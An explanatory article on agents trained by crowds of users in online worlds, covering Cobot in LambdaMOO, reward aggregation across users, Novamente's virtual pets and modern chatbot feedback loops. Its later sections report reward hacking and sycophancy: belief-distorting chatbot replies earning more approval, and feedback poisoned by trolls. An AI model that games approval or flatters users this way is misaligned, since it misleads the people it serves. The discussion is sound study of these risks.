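# AI agents taught by crowds of users in online virtual worlds

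## How people teach an agent through a shared online world

A crowd-taught agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to signals from many users, most of them unpaid and unvetted. Users may type a reward command, vote, correct a mistake, or simply chat with the program and come back the next day. Researchers have built such agents since about 2000, at first mostly in virtual worlds, which are persistent online spaces, in text or in 3D, where many people act through characters at the same time. In these worlds, an agent perceives its surroundings and chooses actions, usually through a character of its own. Companies now use the same basic method to train chatbots and coding assistants on their customers' reactions.

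### Why researchers chose virtual worlds

*Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) explains the choice to put a chat agent into LambdaMOO, a text-based world built largely by its users, by comparing the agent with a robot. A robot needs a body, cameras, motors and patient strangers to learn manners from, while a character in a text world needs only a user account. The agent can sense events easily because the software already represents each one as a command that one character has carried out, often on another. It can also act easily, since it issues the same commands as everyone else. Because events are represented as commands, the world is also simple to record, and a log can show who did what to whom and what happened next.

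LambdaMOO's residents mattered as much as the software because they were used to playing with programmed objects, such as an automated bartender that served virtual drinks and made small talk. They were therefore likely to interact with a new artificial character.

An experiment in a live community can't be repeated exactly, because the people and their moods change. Users who have come to talk to their friends also have little patience with a program that keeps interrupting, which limits how often the agent can try something and find out whether they like it.

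### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train an agent from people's approval. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that rates how good its behaviour was. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in a given situation, usually a set of probabilities. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time.

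Take a character in a virtual tavern that can do three things when somebody walks in: greet them, tell a joke or keep quiet. It starts with no preference. The first visitor happens to get a joke and types a reward command worth +1. The second happens to get a greeting, finds it tiresome and types a punishment worth −1. A simple learning rule would shift the probabilities like this:

| | Greet | Joke | Keep quiet |
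|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After a joke earns +1 | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| After a greeting earns −1 | 18% | 53% | 29% |

Each action has a weight, which starts at 0. To get an action's probability, the program raises e (about 2.72) to the power of that action's weight and divides the result by the sum of these values for all three actions. When a reward r arrives, the weight of the chosen action changes by 0.5 × r × (1 − p), where p is the probability it had at that moment. The weight of each other action changes by −0.5 × r × p, where p is that action's own probability. The 0.5 is the step size. A larger step size makes the character learn faster and also lets a single visitor change its behavior more.

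Nobody judged silence, but its probability changed twice because the three probabilities have to add up to 100%. The second visitor also didn't indicate what would have been better than a greeting. A reward applies only to what the agent has just done, so the agent has to find the alternatives by trying them, which requires some randomness in its choices.

Real agents face many situations, and a policy can give an action different probabilities in a crowded room and an empty one. Agents also have to work out which action a reward belongs to. If a visitor laughs at something the character said a minute ago, and the character has since said something else, a simple program wrongly credits the later remark.

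### Imitation, correction and implicit signals

People can teach an agent without scoring anything. In imitation learning, designers train an agent to copy what people did in similar situations. Given records of a thousand human barkeepers, the tavern character could learn to say hello because most of them do, without any visitor rewarding it. Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett point out in *Raising AI*, a catalogue of ways to tutor artificial learners, that the teacher need not be actively involved. The hard part is for the learner to recognise what the person did and translate it into actions of its own.

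*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes a correction, which improves the agent's own flawed attempt, from a demonstration, which is an example of good behaviour independent of anything the agent has done. A visitor who tells the barkeeper "just say good evening" gives it more information than a punishment would, because the remark includes what to say instead. Making a correction also takes the visitor more effort than giving a single command.

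Feedback can also be explicit or implicit. Users give explicit feedback on purpose to judge the agent, for example with a reward command or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is inferred from what users do anyway, such as hugging a character or continuing to play. In LambdaMOO, Isbell and colleagues accepted both kinds and gave a hug less weight than a formal reward.

Explicit signals, such as a press of the dislike button, are fairly clear but very rare. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a mainstream Chinese AI assistant and found 65 dislikes, 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. Implicit signals are more common, but somebody has to guess what they mean. A person who shares an answer may admire it or want to complain about it. One rule in *UXBench* counts a reader as having skimmed an answer if the next message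 arrives within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the answer, which presumably also catches some fast readers.

### The feedback loop

In a feedback loop, users react to the agent, their reactions change it, and they then react to the changed agent. This loop runs very quickly in some current products. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe one at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor's model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains the model on whether programmers accept or ignore its suggestions, and releases new versions throughout the day. Daily Dose of Data Science reports that Cursor can release an improved version of its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours, after tests meant to catch anything that has got worse.

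The group of users teaching an agent changes as the agent does. Isbell and colleagues noticed that people stopped giving feedback once they had got the behaviour they wanted. Some participants interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people respond to chatbots' mistakes, gave up correcting a system once it "gets basic things wrong more than twice". According to *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020), people also stop teaching because they get bored or tired. The people who teach the tenth version are therefore unlikely to be a fair sample of those who taught the first, and a fall in complaints may mean either that the agent has improved or that dissatisfied users have left.

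This makes trends hard to interpret, even for those who run the system. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tracked feedback from users of the chatbot Claude between late 2024 and late 2025. A growing share of it concerned conversations that might distort a user's beliefs or take over decisions the user ought to make. The models changed over that year, but the people sending feedback and their trust in AI may have changed too, and the data could not separate these explanations.

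Errors can also build up from one round of training to the next. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested the whole cycle with simulated users. A small language model attempted 30 tasks a day in a mock online shop, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one version, the judge was a separate program that read the users' reactions and counted polite resignation as success. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training. Another version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It kept four of five runs close to the best achievable performance for two weeks, but those runs then declined too because clean training examples were scarce. Over 97 two-week runs, the larger the share of failures among the training examples, the worse the model ended up (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering).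 The users were programs, so the experiment is better evidence about how errors compound than about how often real people mislead an agent.

### Four problems with learning from a crowd

User feedback can be sparse or mistaken, so an agent that fails may learn nothing, or learn that it did well. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat tool for software developers, users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), 1.25% of users' messages contained positive feedback, since people who have what they need often just leave. Users who do respond may not know whether the agent succeeded. In another of Kongsilp's experiments, simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database behind it, and 80% of what the model learned from them consisted of failures they had thanked it for.

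Researchers disagree about how useful such feedback is. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that lessons drawn from real chat logs helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) put much of the blame for such results on the AI judges that researchers use to compare answers. They had two models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, a judge model chose that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

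These results call for some caution because another AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators. On answers that the researchers had deliberately spoiled, agreement was strong and feedback still helped, so the basic finding looks sound. Repairing one answer is also easier than training a model on thousands of complaints, where a wrong lesson affects everybody.

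The second problem is that users disagree. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, a correction that should not apply to everyone who asks about pasta. When they used a model to sort feedback from real conversations, it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to all users asking the same question. Averaging the signals does not resolve such conflicts. If half of the tavern's visitors reward jokes with +1 and the other half punish them with −1, the average is 0, the same as if nobody cared. The method a system uses to combine signals from different users into one training signal or action is called its aggregation rule, and averaging is only one option.

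Some users, called trolls, deliberately give an agent bad input or false feedback. A false +1 looks like any other +1, and one person with twenty accounts can look like twenty people. A sincere enthusiast who rewards the agent all evening can skew its policy in much the same way, so limiting how far any one user can move the policy is useful even when everyone means well.

The last problem, reward hacking, remains even when every user is honest and attentive. It means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Bieger and colleagues give the example of a chess pupil who earns points for capturing pieces. If the points matter too much, the pupil may pass up a winning move to prolong the game and capture more. Users' approval can be hacked like any other measure. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations they had flagged as potentially distorting a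 user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. Those users were presumably sincere and liked the answers. More feedback averages out random errors, but it cannot help when most of the errors are in the same direction.

Replacing the users with a reward model, a learned program that predicts how people would judge a piece of behaviour, does not necessarily help either. Sharma and colleagues tested one that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it still sometimes scored the more troubling reply higher. It can help to have someone watch the agent's behaviour as well as its score. Cursor, for example, changed the reward it used for Composer after monitoring revealed behaviour the company did not want.

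### From a tavern to a billion users

How badly a system suffers from these problems depends largely on its design. Regular users have reasons to teach carefully that passing strangers lack, because they will meet the agent again. The kind of signal users give also matters, as does whether they can see the result they are judging. The system needs a rule for combining feedback, which determines whose wishes prevail when users disagree. It also needs to limit each user's influence, or the most persistent user will determine what the agent learns. In LambdaMOO, Isbell and colleagues addressed both conflicting wishes and individual influence by learning a separate policy for each user and mixing the policies of whoever was present.

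The same questions apply to chatbots, even though most of them do not operate in a virtual world. Their developers also collect reactions from a large, mostly unvetted public, train on them and release the changed system to the same public. The agent in LambdaMOO learned from 254 people, whereas OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users. In a shared room, people can watch one another teach the agent, complain about the result and argue over it. Chatbot users mostly see only their own conversations, so something bad that a chatbot has learned can reach a great many people before anyone notices that others are seeing it too.

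## Cobot: a chat agent rewarded by 254 users of LambdaMOO

Pavel Curtis founded LambdaMOO at the research centre Xerox PARC in 1990. It is a MUD, or multi-user dungeon, a kind of online world that grew out of text-based role-playing games. Users read descriptions of the rooms in a large mansion, type commands to move around and talk to whoever is in the same room. They can also make their characters act with commands called verbs. If somebody types "comfort buster", everyone in the room sees a line in which that person's character comforts Buster. Users wrote most of the verbs themselves. In 2000 LambdaMOO had about 5,000 active accounts, and many of its users had known one another for years.

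Cobot logged in as any user would. From September 1999 it spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people. Regulars met there, and newcomers often wandered in because guests tended to arrive in the Linen Closet next door. Isbell and colleagues report that Cobot counted more than 2.9 million events over about a year, or roughly one every eleven seconds.

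### How Cobot became a regular

At first Cobot answered one or two questions about why it was there and did nothing else. About 3 in every 1,000 events in the room were directed at it. It then recorded who did what to whom for a month, after which its developers let users query the records. Users could ask whom they interacted with most, or whose behaviour resembled their own. Interactions with Cobot rose to more than 50 per 1,000 events, over twice the figure for the next most popular character.

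The developers later taught Cobot to return hugs and to hold crude conversations. It searched a few long documents for sentences that shared words with what a user had typed, and replied with one of those sentences. The first document was the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and one user soon complained that the developers were turning Cobot into a communist. Many replies made no sense, but users seemed to forget those and remember the apt ones.

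Cobot also learned by imitation. The popular verb "zap" gives another character a shock of static electricity, which some users meant as a friendly greeting and others as a sign of extreme displeasure. Cobot worked out its response, without any definition of "zap", from how people had reacted when the same user zapped them, or from similar cases if it had no record of that user. However, Cobot could only use imitation to respond. Its developers also wanted it to start interactions, but the users' tastes kept shifting and the developers could not write rules for when a joke or a change of subject would be welcome, so they decided to let the users teach it.

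Cobot kept all its older functions during the experiment. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, thought this was perhaps necessary, because those functions were largely why people accepted Cobot. The functions gave Cobot a ready supply of teachers, but they also make its popularity weak evidence of how well it learned.

### Nine actions and two kinds of reward

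The learning version started on 10 May 2000. Every few minutes it picked one of nine actions:

| Type | Actions | What Cobot did |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | Did nothing until its next turn |
| Topic starters | 4 | Proposed talking about sports, proposed talking about politics, or quoted a sentence from the sports or politics pages of the *Boston Globe* |
| Roll calls | 2 | Started a roll call with a noun, or with a verb phrase, from recent conversation |
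| Social commentary | 1 | Remarked on the state of the room, for example "It sure is quiet" |
| Introductions | 1 | Introduced two users whom it had never seen interact |

A roll call was a word game on LambdaMOO. Someone who was sick of hearing about Monica Lewinsky might announce "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL", and everyone who felt the same would join in.

By 10 October Cobot had taken 63,123 of these actions, an average of one every three and a half minutes. The developers had set the rate beforehand with a few friendly users in a private room. The short list of actions limited what anyone could teach Cobot. A malicious user could get it to make more roll calls but not to make up insults, although a roll call might repeat something unpleasant that a person had just typed.

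Any user could type a reward or punish command at any time. Verbs such as hug and spank, which users had already been using to show Cobot approval or disapproval long before it could learn from them, also counted, but for less. Feedback that arrived before Cobot's next action counted towards its latest one, and the learning algorithm passed some of the credit back to earlier situations.

This rule could credit the wrong action, because Cobot also replied to people between its unprompted actions and did not tell them which were replies and which were unprompted. A hug for a funny reply might therefore be counted as a reward for a sports headline from two minutes before. Isbell and colleagues treated such mistakes as noise and did not estimate how common they were. Hugs and spanks were probably credited to the wrong action more often than the formal commands, because people were used to hugging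 and spanking Cobot in response to its replies.

Cobot's choices depended on the social situation as well as on past rewards. For each user, it tracked how active they were, how much attention they were getting and how many of their usual companions were around. It also tracked the recent use of verbs such as grin and smile, the pace of events, the room it was in and whether anyone had just held a roll call. Each feature had a weight for each action, which raised or lowered the action's probability when the feature was present. Another feature was always on while the user was present, and its weights recorded what that person liked regardless of circumstances.

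### A separate policy for each user

Cobot learned a separate value function for each user, an estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each situation. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues give three reasons in *Cobot* for not pooling everyone's feedback into a single function.

Users wanted different things, so Cobot had to take into account who was present. A single learner trained on everyone's pooled rewards would have had to learn that identity mattered.

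Cobot also had to learn quickly. It received fewer than 700 training examples a month, and people would lose interest if their teaching had no visible effect. Roughly 250 users, each present or absent, can form 2^250 groups, far too many to learn about one at a time. Cobot used a separate learner for each user, so it never had to represent these combinations.

The developers also correctly expected a few people to do far more than their share of the teaching. They did not want those people's tastes to determine how Cobot treated everyone else.

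When several users were in the room, Cobot acted on a mixture of their policies. For the method, Isbell and colleagues refer readers to a paper by one of their number. Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the problem that different people's rewards are not comparable. One person may hand out numbers twice as large as another's, and that should not bring twice the control. His solution is to give each person present a vote of fixed size:

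π(x, a) = Σ α_s(x) · v_s(x, a) ÷ Σ α_s(x)

Here π(x, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation x, and the sums run over the users s who are present. v_s(x, a) is the share of user s's vote in situation x that goes to action a, and these shares add up to 1 across the actions. α_s(x) is the influence that user s assigns to situation x. Each user's influence adds up to 1 across all situations, so a user who assigns more to one situation has less for the others.

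The program estimates from past rewards which policy each user would like best, then casts these votes on their behalf. It adjusts each person's vote to bring the combined policy as close as possible to what that person wants, given how it has voted for the others. It repeats this until no change to a single person's vote would help that person, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

Shelton's simplest example has one situation, two actions and two users. Suppose the actions are roll calls and social commentary, Ana wants only roll calls, and Ben wants an equal mix. (The names and the LambdaMOO setting are additions.) The program gives Ana's whole vote to roll calls. If it split Ben's vote evenly, roll calls would have a probability of (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 75%, more than he wants. It therefore gives his whole vote to commentary, so each action has a probability of 50%. This gives Ben the mix he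 wants, but Ana gets roll calls only half the time. Shelton accepts that whether this is the right compromise depends on the problem.

When Ana leaves, the program can recalculate Ben's vote and keep the equal mix without further training, because it stored his preference. If it had stored only his vote, the agent would now make nothing but social commentary, which Ben never asked for. Being able to recalculate votes was useful in the Living Room, where people came and went all day.

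Shelton also tested the method in a simulated maze with two loops that meet at a junction. One user rewarded the agent for each trip round the left loop and the other for each trip round the right. If the agent adds up the rewards, it can maximize the total by circling one loop forever, which leaves the other user with nothing. If it averages the two users' ideal policies, it dithers near the junction because the two preferences cancel out. Under Shelton's method, both users spent most of their influence on the junction, where they disagreed. The agent chose a direction at random there and then went quickly round the loop, so each user was served about half the time. A majority vote, which Twitch audiences later used to steer agents, could not have settled a tie between two people and would have ignored the minority in a group of three.

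Cobot cannot have used the published algorithm unchanged. Shelton's version assumes a limited set of distinct situations, but many of Cobot's features could take any value on a continuous scale. Isbell and colleagues describe their learning algorithm as a variant of another technique, policy gradient, and do not give the formula they used for mixing. The example of Ana and Ben therefore illustrates the principle but may not match what Cobot would have done.

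The limit also applied to characters, so a person who brought several of them into the room would presumably have had several votes.

### A few people did most of the teaching

Of the 63,123 actions, 3,171 (about 5%) received feedback. The feedback came from 254 users, but 218 of them responded to 20 actions or fewer, and only 15 responded to 50 or more. The most active, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, responded to 594 actions, nearly a fifth of those that received any feedback.

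Twenty responses spread over nine actions come to about two per action, which is too few to reveal a preference unless it is very strong. Cobot learned something definite from only a handful of the 254 users who taught it, and for the vast majority it learned a policy close to random choice. Isbell and colleagues suggest that these users gave too little feedback, and that some may have had no consistent preferences to learn.

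User M was one of these, and so was User S, who responded to 69 actions. The table compares their policies with random choice using entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions. Entropy is the sum of each action's probability times the natural logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. It is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and about 2.2 if the agent picks among nine actions at random.

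| | User M | User S | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that received feedback | 594 | 69 | n/a |
| Favourite type of action | Roll calls, 99% | Social commentary, 38% | 11% for each action |
| Entropy of the learned policy | 0.03 | 1.93 | 2.2 |
| Equally likely actions that would give the same entropy | About 1 | About 7 | 9 |

User M's figure is so low that nearly all of the 99% must have gone to one of the two kinds of roll call. User S's policy was much less concentrated, though it still chose commentary more than three times as often as random choice would have. User S also tended to respond to an action more than once. The rewards and punishments came to 105.93 points over 69 actions, or about 1.5 points per action, compared with 1.02 for User M.

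When User M or User S came in, Cobot's public behaviour shifted markedly towards the actions that person had rewarded, and when they left it returned to a more even mix. Isbell and colleagues ranked the nine actions by the rewards User M had given, by the learned policy and by how Cobot's behaviour changed in M's presence. The three rankings agreed almost perfectly.

One user could have this effect, despite the limit on individual influence, because most of the others had expressed no clear preference. If Cobot took a plain average of the policies of User M and nine users with random policies, M's favourite action, the roll call, would come up about 20% of the time instead of 11%. Weighting users equally limits how far one determined teacher can move the agent, but that teacher still chooses the direction when nobody else has a preference.

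If Cobot had used a single policy for the whole community, it would probably have followed M's preferences everywhere. That would have bothered User O, who especially disliked roll calls when Cobot kept repeating them. Cobot learned this, along with a few other preferences that depended on circumstances. User C's preferences changed when everyone was already making roll calls one after another. User P, unusually, followed Cobot to its own room and trained it in private, and seemed to want different things from it there than in the Living Room.

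The evidence for these finer lessons is weaker. Isbell and colleagues looked for features whose weights pointed in a different direction from the user's general preferences, then checked whether the difference made sense given what they had seen of the user. They call this check anecdotal. For User B, they found that the presence of friends had a small effect, and speculated that B paid less attention to Cobot when friends were around.

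### Why reward fell while Cobot was learning

Researchers normally judge a reinforcement learner by its average reward, which should rise as the learner improves. Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, even for Users M and S, whose preferences it had plainly learned.

Isbell and colleagues also added up all feedback regardless of sign, and that total fell too, so people were responding less in general. If they had been growing annoyed, punishments should have increased.

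They offer two reasons. The first is that users' tastes changed while Cobot was learning them. People in LambdaMOO valued novelty, and many objects there had been exciting when they were new and irritating a few months later. The second is that contented users stopped rewarding Cobot for getting things right and let the occasional mistake pass.

Later research gives the second explanation some support. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which credits Isbell and colleagues with the first software agent to learn from both human reward and punishment, describes an experiment by Knox and colleagues. They made an agent behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. The trainers gave more feedback, and the agent performed worse. So frequent feedback can mean that an agent is behaving badly, and a system that tried to maximize feedback might learn to be annoying.

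Some later algorithms deal with this by treating feedback as a comment on the agent's current behavior. A trainer can then give less praise as the agent improves without the algorithm counting the drop as failure.

Isbell and colleagues used two tests in place of average reward to evaluate Cobot. They checked whether the policy learned for each user matched the rewards that user had given, and whether Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that policy when the user was around. These tests show that Cobot learned from the rewards and acted on what it learned, but not that anyone enjoyed the Living Room more as a result.

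If User M had grown bored with roll calls after three months and stopped responding to Cobot, both tests would still have come out well, just as they would for a satisfied user. In a simple learner like the tavern character, an action that gets no reward doesn't change the weights, so the policy would keep favouring roll calls. It would still match the record of M's rewards, and Cobot would still make more roll calls when M walked in.

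The developers could have asked M. They could also have withheld the learned policy on randomly chosen days to see whether M started rewarding and punishing again, which would have suggested that M still cared. The experiment had no such comparison and no group of users whose feedback Cobot ignored, and it was run only once, in one community. The developers' explanation of the falling reward is plausible, and the fall does not prove that Cobot was getting worse. But it is unknown how much of the fall came from satisfaction and how much from boredom.

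Anyone judging a similar system therefore needs some evidence from people who have stopped responding.

### What Cobot did to the Living Room

Cobot's statistics were changing how users behaved around it well before it learned from rewards. Cobot would list its favourite "playmates", the people who interacted with it most, and users began competing to move up the list or to be ranked the "most hugged". A user called Sparklebug was delighted to come out ahead of HFh, Isbell's character: "I've worked SO hard to beat HFh!" Another user, Gabaldon, found that Sparklebug was seventh on his list of companions while he was only nineteenth on hers, and told her that he couldn't play with her so much any more. A third, Spitboy, began asking Cobot who was like him so that he could start a conversation with them.

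The developers encouraged some of this. After seeing how users reacted to the statistics, they added relative rankings to give users more to talk about. The effects were stronger than the developers had expected, and they had to introduce controls.

The main complaint was spam, which in LambdaMOO meant unwanted text filling the room. People repeatedly queried Cobot aloud, and everyone present had to read the answers. Isbell and colleagues reported in 2000 that some users thought Cobot had "irreparably changed the nature of the Living Room". Some female characters said that more young men were hanging around because of Cobot. The developers had some evidence that total interaction had increased, but could not tell whether the mix of visitors had changed or whether Cobot was responsible.

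They had tried to prevent trouble from the start. Isbell spent several months as an ordinary user, making friends and floating the idea, before Cobot arrived. Cobot recorded only what happened in its presence and did not repeat people's words from its records. Users could generally ask only about themselves, and it whispered the answers unless they asked for them aloud. When this turned out not to be enough, people had several ways to restrain it:

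| Control | Who could use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gag (a general LambdaMOO command) | Any user | Hid everything Cobot said from that user |
| Silence | Any user | Stopped Cobot from speaking aloud to anyone for a random length of time, though it could still whisper |
| Ignore | Cobot's owners and a group of chosen regulars | Stopped Cobot from interacting with a particular player, except for an occasional notice that it was ignoring them |
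| Opt-out | Any user | Kept that user out of Cobot's statistics, though it still replied to them |

The silence command let one annoyed person quiet Cobot for the whole room, even if most people there liked it. The ignore command worked because the regulars knew who the troublemakers were. The developers of Tay and BlenderBot 3 did not have this advantage when they had to filter feedback or abuse from strangers.

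These controls made Cobot easier to tolerate, but they may also have kept some users' dislike out of its training. Users who gagged Cobot no longer saw its roll calls and headlines, so they had little reason to punish it for them. The people who found Cobot most irritating could stop teaching it on the first day, while User M gave feedback on 594 actions.

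## Novamente's virtual pets: one learning system taught by many owners

Cobot kept each user's lessons separate. In 2007 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran the company Novamente, proposed releasing large numbers of teachable virtual animals into online worlds, where their owners would train them. He wanted to pool the lessons so that every animal could benefit. The obvious place to start was Second Life, a 3D world where people act through characters called avatars and build most of the surroundings.

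Goertzel's long-term goal was artificial general intelligence, a system that can pursue many kinds of complex goal in many kinds of situation. Deep Blue, the chess computer that had beaten the world champion, could not play draughts. Goertzel thought people in virtual worlds could give a more flexible program much of the human knowledge it needed just by playing with it.

### Why Goertzel wanted a crowd

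In an interview for UgoTrade's *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007), Goertzel argued that anyone who releases virtual babies or pets gets a huge number of people to teach them. Like Cobot's developers, he thought a virtual body was much cheaper than a robot, and a company can hand out as many as it likes. Many online games already had AI characters, but the games were so narrow that the characters needed little flexibility. In an open-ended world, owners might want a pet to learn almost anything.

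The owners would teach for fun, and some might pay. Goertzel suggested small charges for new abilities, school fees for virtual babies, and letting companies hire virtual agents as employees.

Talking parrots were to come later. Goertzel argued for them in a blog post, *On the Merits of Parrots*, and in its subtitle he proposed "the wisdom of crowds" as a way to educate young AIs. In a New Scientist article of March 2008, which a robotics blog reprinted as *Virtual pets that can learn* (2010), he said that learning gestures could prepare pets to learn language, as it does for young children. A parrot is a sensible choice because people expect little of its conversation. It could start with a few phrases and improve as people talked to it, which would presumably attract more people.

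Steve Grand, who created the AI game Creatures in the 1990s, liked the approach but doubted that a virtual world was rich enough. In *Virtual pets that can learn*, he compared learning from what a Second Life character can sense to painting a picture "while looking through a drinking straw". Having a million owners would not have given the pets richer senses. But language models have since learned fluent English from text alone, with less sensory information than a Second Life dog had, so Grand's doubt was wrong about language. The models' success partly supports Goertzel, since their knowledge came from a mass of people, though most of those people were writing for one another and did not know they were teaching a machine.

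### Teaching a dog to fetch

Goertzel, Cassio Pennachin and six colleagues described their teaching method, imitative-reinforcement-corrective learning, in *An Integrative Methodology for Teaching Embodied Non-Linguistic Agents*, a paper for AGI-08, the first Conference on Artificial General Intelligence. The system searches for a procedure, a small program that produces the behaviour the teacher wants, and the teacher guides the search in three ways.

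The teacher demonstrates the behaviour. The system uses the demonstration to estimate how good each candidate procedure is, so it can discard bad ones without anyone having to watch them. When the pet tries a promising procedure, the teacher's praise or scolding is the actual score. The teacher can also correct the pet's behaviour during an attempt.

Goertzel taught his dogs fetch and other tricks by showing them. An owner might type "I am going to teach you to fetch" to tell the dog that it is about to learn a new trick and what the trick is called. A friend then throws a ball, and the owner plays the part of the dog by running to the ball, picking it up, carrying it back and dropping it.

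Software in Second Life gives the dog the 3D coordinates of everything nearby, so it doesn't need a camera to follow its teacher's movements. It can recognise a leg by its geometry, which is hard for robots. If a trick depends on how the teacher moves, the system maps the teacher's legs onto the dog's. The dog then tries variations, because its legs are a different size and shape.

The system now compares candidate procedures with the demonstration. The ones below, and their scores, are a simplified illustration:

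| Candidate procedure | Demonstrated steps it reproduces | Owner's response |
|---|---|---|
| Run to the ball | 1 of 4 | None, since the dog does not perform it |
| Run to the ball and pick it up | 2 of 4 | None, since the dog does not perform it |
| Run to the ball, pick it up, carry it to the spot the throw came from and drop it | 4 of 4 | "Bad dog" |
| Run to the ball, pick it up, carry it to the thrower and drop it | 4 of 4 | "Good dog" |

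The last two candidates fit the demonstration equally well because the friend stood still. They lead to different behavior only when the friend throws the ball and wanders off. The dog then delivers the ball to an empty patch of grass, and the owner's scolding rules out the third procedure. If the dog later understands the task but drops the ball too far away, the owner can tell it to come closer.

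The developers could switch the system between two ways of searching. Hillclimbing makes small changes to one candidate, keeping each change that improves the estimate. It could get from the first row of the table to the second by adding a step. This is quick, but it gets stuck when no single change helps, even if two changes together would. This could happen with faking a shot in football, another trick Goertzel's dogs learned, because the dog has to begin a kick and then stop short. An owner might not praise a dog that only begins the kick, since it ends up shooting, or one that only stops, since nothing happens.

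Probabilistic evolutionary learning works with a population of candidates. The system picks the better ones, estimates which parts tend to occur together in them, and makes those combinations more common in the next generation. This method can find pairs of changes that hillclimbing would miss, but it has to assess many more candidates.

Owners could also teach things by accident. Novamente gave the pets hunger, thirst and a tendency to explore, as well as a desire for praise. Each pet recorded what happened to it and looked for patterns that predicted satisfying these drives. A dog could learn to touch its bowl whenever a human walked in because doing so made food more likely. Goertzel called this rudimentary communication by gesture. An owner who feeds a begging dog is therefore training it, regardless of what they say to it.

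Goertzel claimed in the New Scientist article that people could teach his pets almost anything, including things their programmers had never imagined. The tricks he listed there fall far short of that: fetch, a simple dance and some basic football skills. But the method is more open-ended than Cobot's. The pets assemble their own procedures, so no fixed list of actions limits what a malicious user can teach them.

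### One mind behind many pets

Each pet was to have its own "brain", but Novamente's servers would pool knowledge from all of them. Once one dog had mastered a trick, the others would learn it much more easily. Procedures suit this kind of sharing because the server can copy one to another dog, which can presumably start its own search from it.

The pets could still differ in character. *OpenCog*, an article about the open-source AI platform that grew out of Novamente's work, describes plans for virtual pets in another world, realXtend. Each pet would have spontaneous behaviours that depended on its personality, as well as tricks that people had taught it. Two dogs might know the same version of fetch, but one might keep trying to get people to play while the other waited to be invited.

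Deb Roy, an AI researcher at MIT, worried that people would get tired of training their pets. Goertzel answered that pooling would make the pets learn faster as more people used them. Suppose, for illustration, that a dog needs 20 attempts to learn fetch from nothing, and 3 if it starts from a shared procedure. Ten thousand owners working separately would have to watch 200,000 attempts in total, compared with about 30,000 with pooling.

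The first owner might instead teach the dog, as a prank, to drop the ball on the nearest stranger, and the server would share that version. If each of the other owners then needed 25 attempts to undo this and teach the normal game, the total would rise to about 250,000 attempts, more than if the owners had not pooled their teaching at all.

The server could limit the damage by replacing a shared procedure as soon as a few owners reject it, but then a few pranksters could remove a good one. It could instead wait until several owners had independently taught the same version, but that would slow down honest teachers. Well-meaning owners also disagree. Some want the dog to bring the ball to their feet, while others prefer that it run away with the ball so they can chase it. Goertzel did not explain in the article how the servers would choose between conflicting lessons, although a shared mind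 needs some aggregation rule to decide what to share.

Owners can see the result of a physical trick. If a dog drops a ball on a stranger, its owner will notice and can scold it. Facts and manners are harder to check. If a parrot has learned something false about a place its owner has never visited, the owner may well find the claim interesting and praise the parrot.

### Would pranksters want a good parrot?

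Goertzel argued that even pranksters would have a reason to teach the parrots properly, because they too would have more fun with a parrot that communicates well. He was responding to people who worried that pranksters would ruin the parrots.

This is a good argument about some of what a parrot has to learn. A prankster who teaches it that "ball" means tree can no longer talk to it about balls, and the gibberish soon stops being funny. Anyone who wants to use a language, for kind or cruel purposes, needs its words to mean what others mean by them.

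But a user can want a fluent parrot without wanting a truthful or decent one. For example, a user might want the parrot to insult newcomers by name and give them false directions. The insults will be sharper if the parrot speaks well, and the directions will mislead only people who can understand them. This user therefore has good reason to correct the parrot's grammar and then praise it for the insult.

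The argument has a second weakness, which affects even the teaching of language. If a million people are teaching the parrots, each person has almost no effect on how well they speak. A prankster may sincerely prefer well-spoken parrots and still teach nonsense for an evening, because the joke is immediate and any harm falls on other owners. Somebody who expects to keep a parrot for years has more reason to be careful, as Cobot's regulars did, but pooling would teach that owner's parrot the lessons of passing strangers too. Two later public chatbots, Tay and BlenderBot 3, provide better evidence of how much harm such users do in practice.

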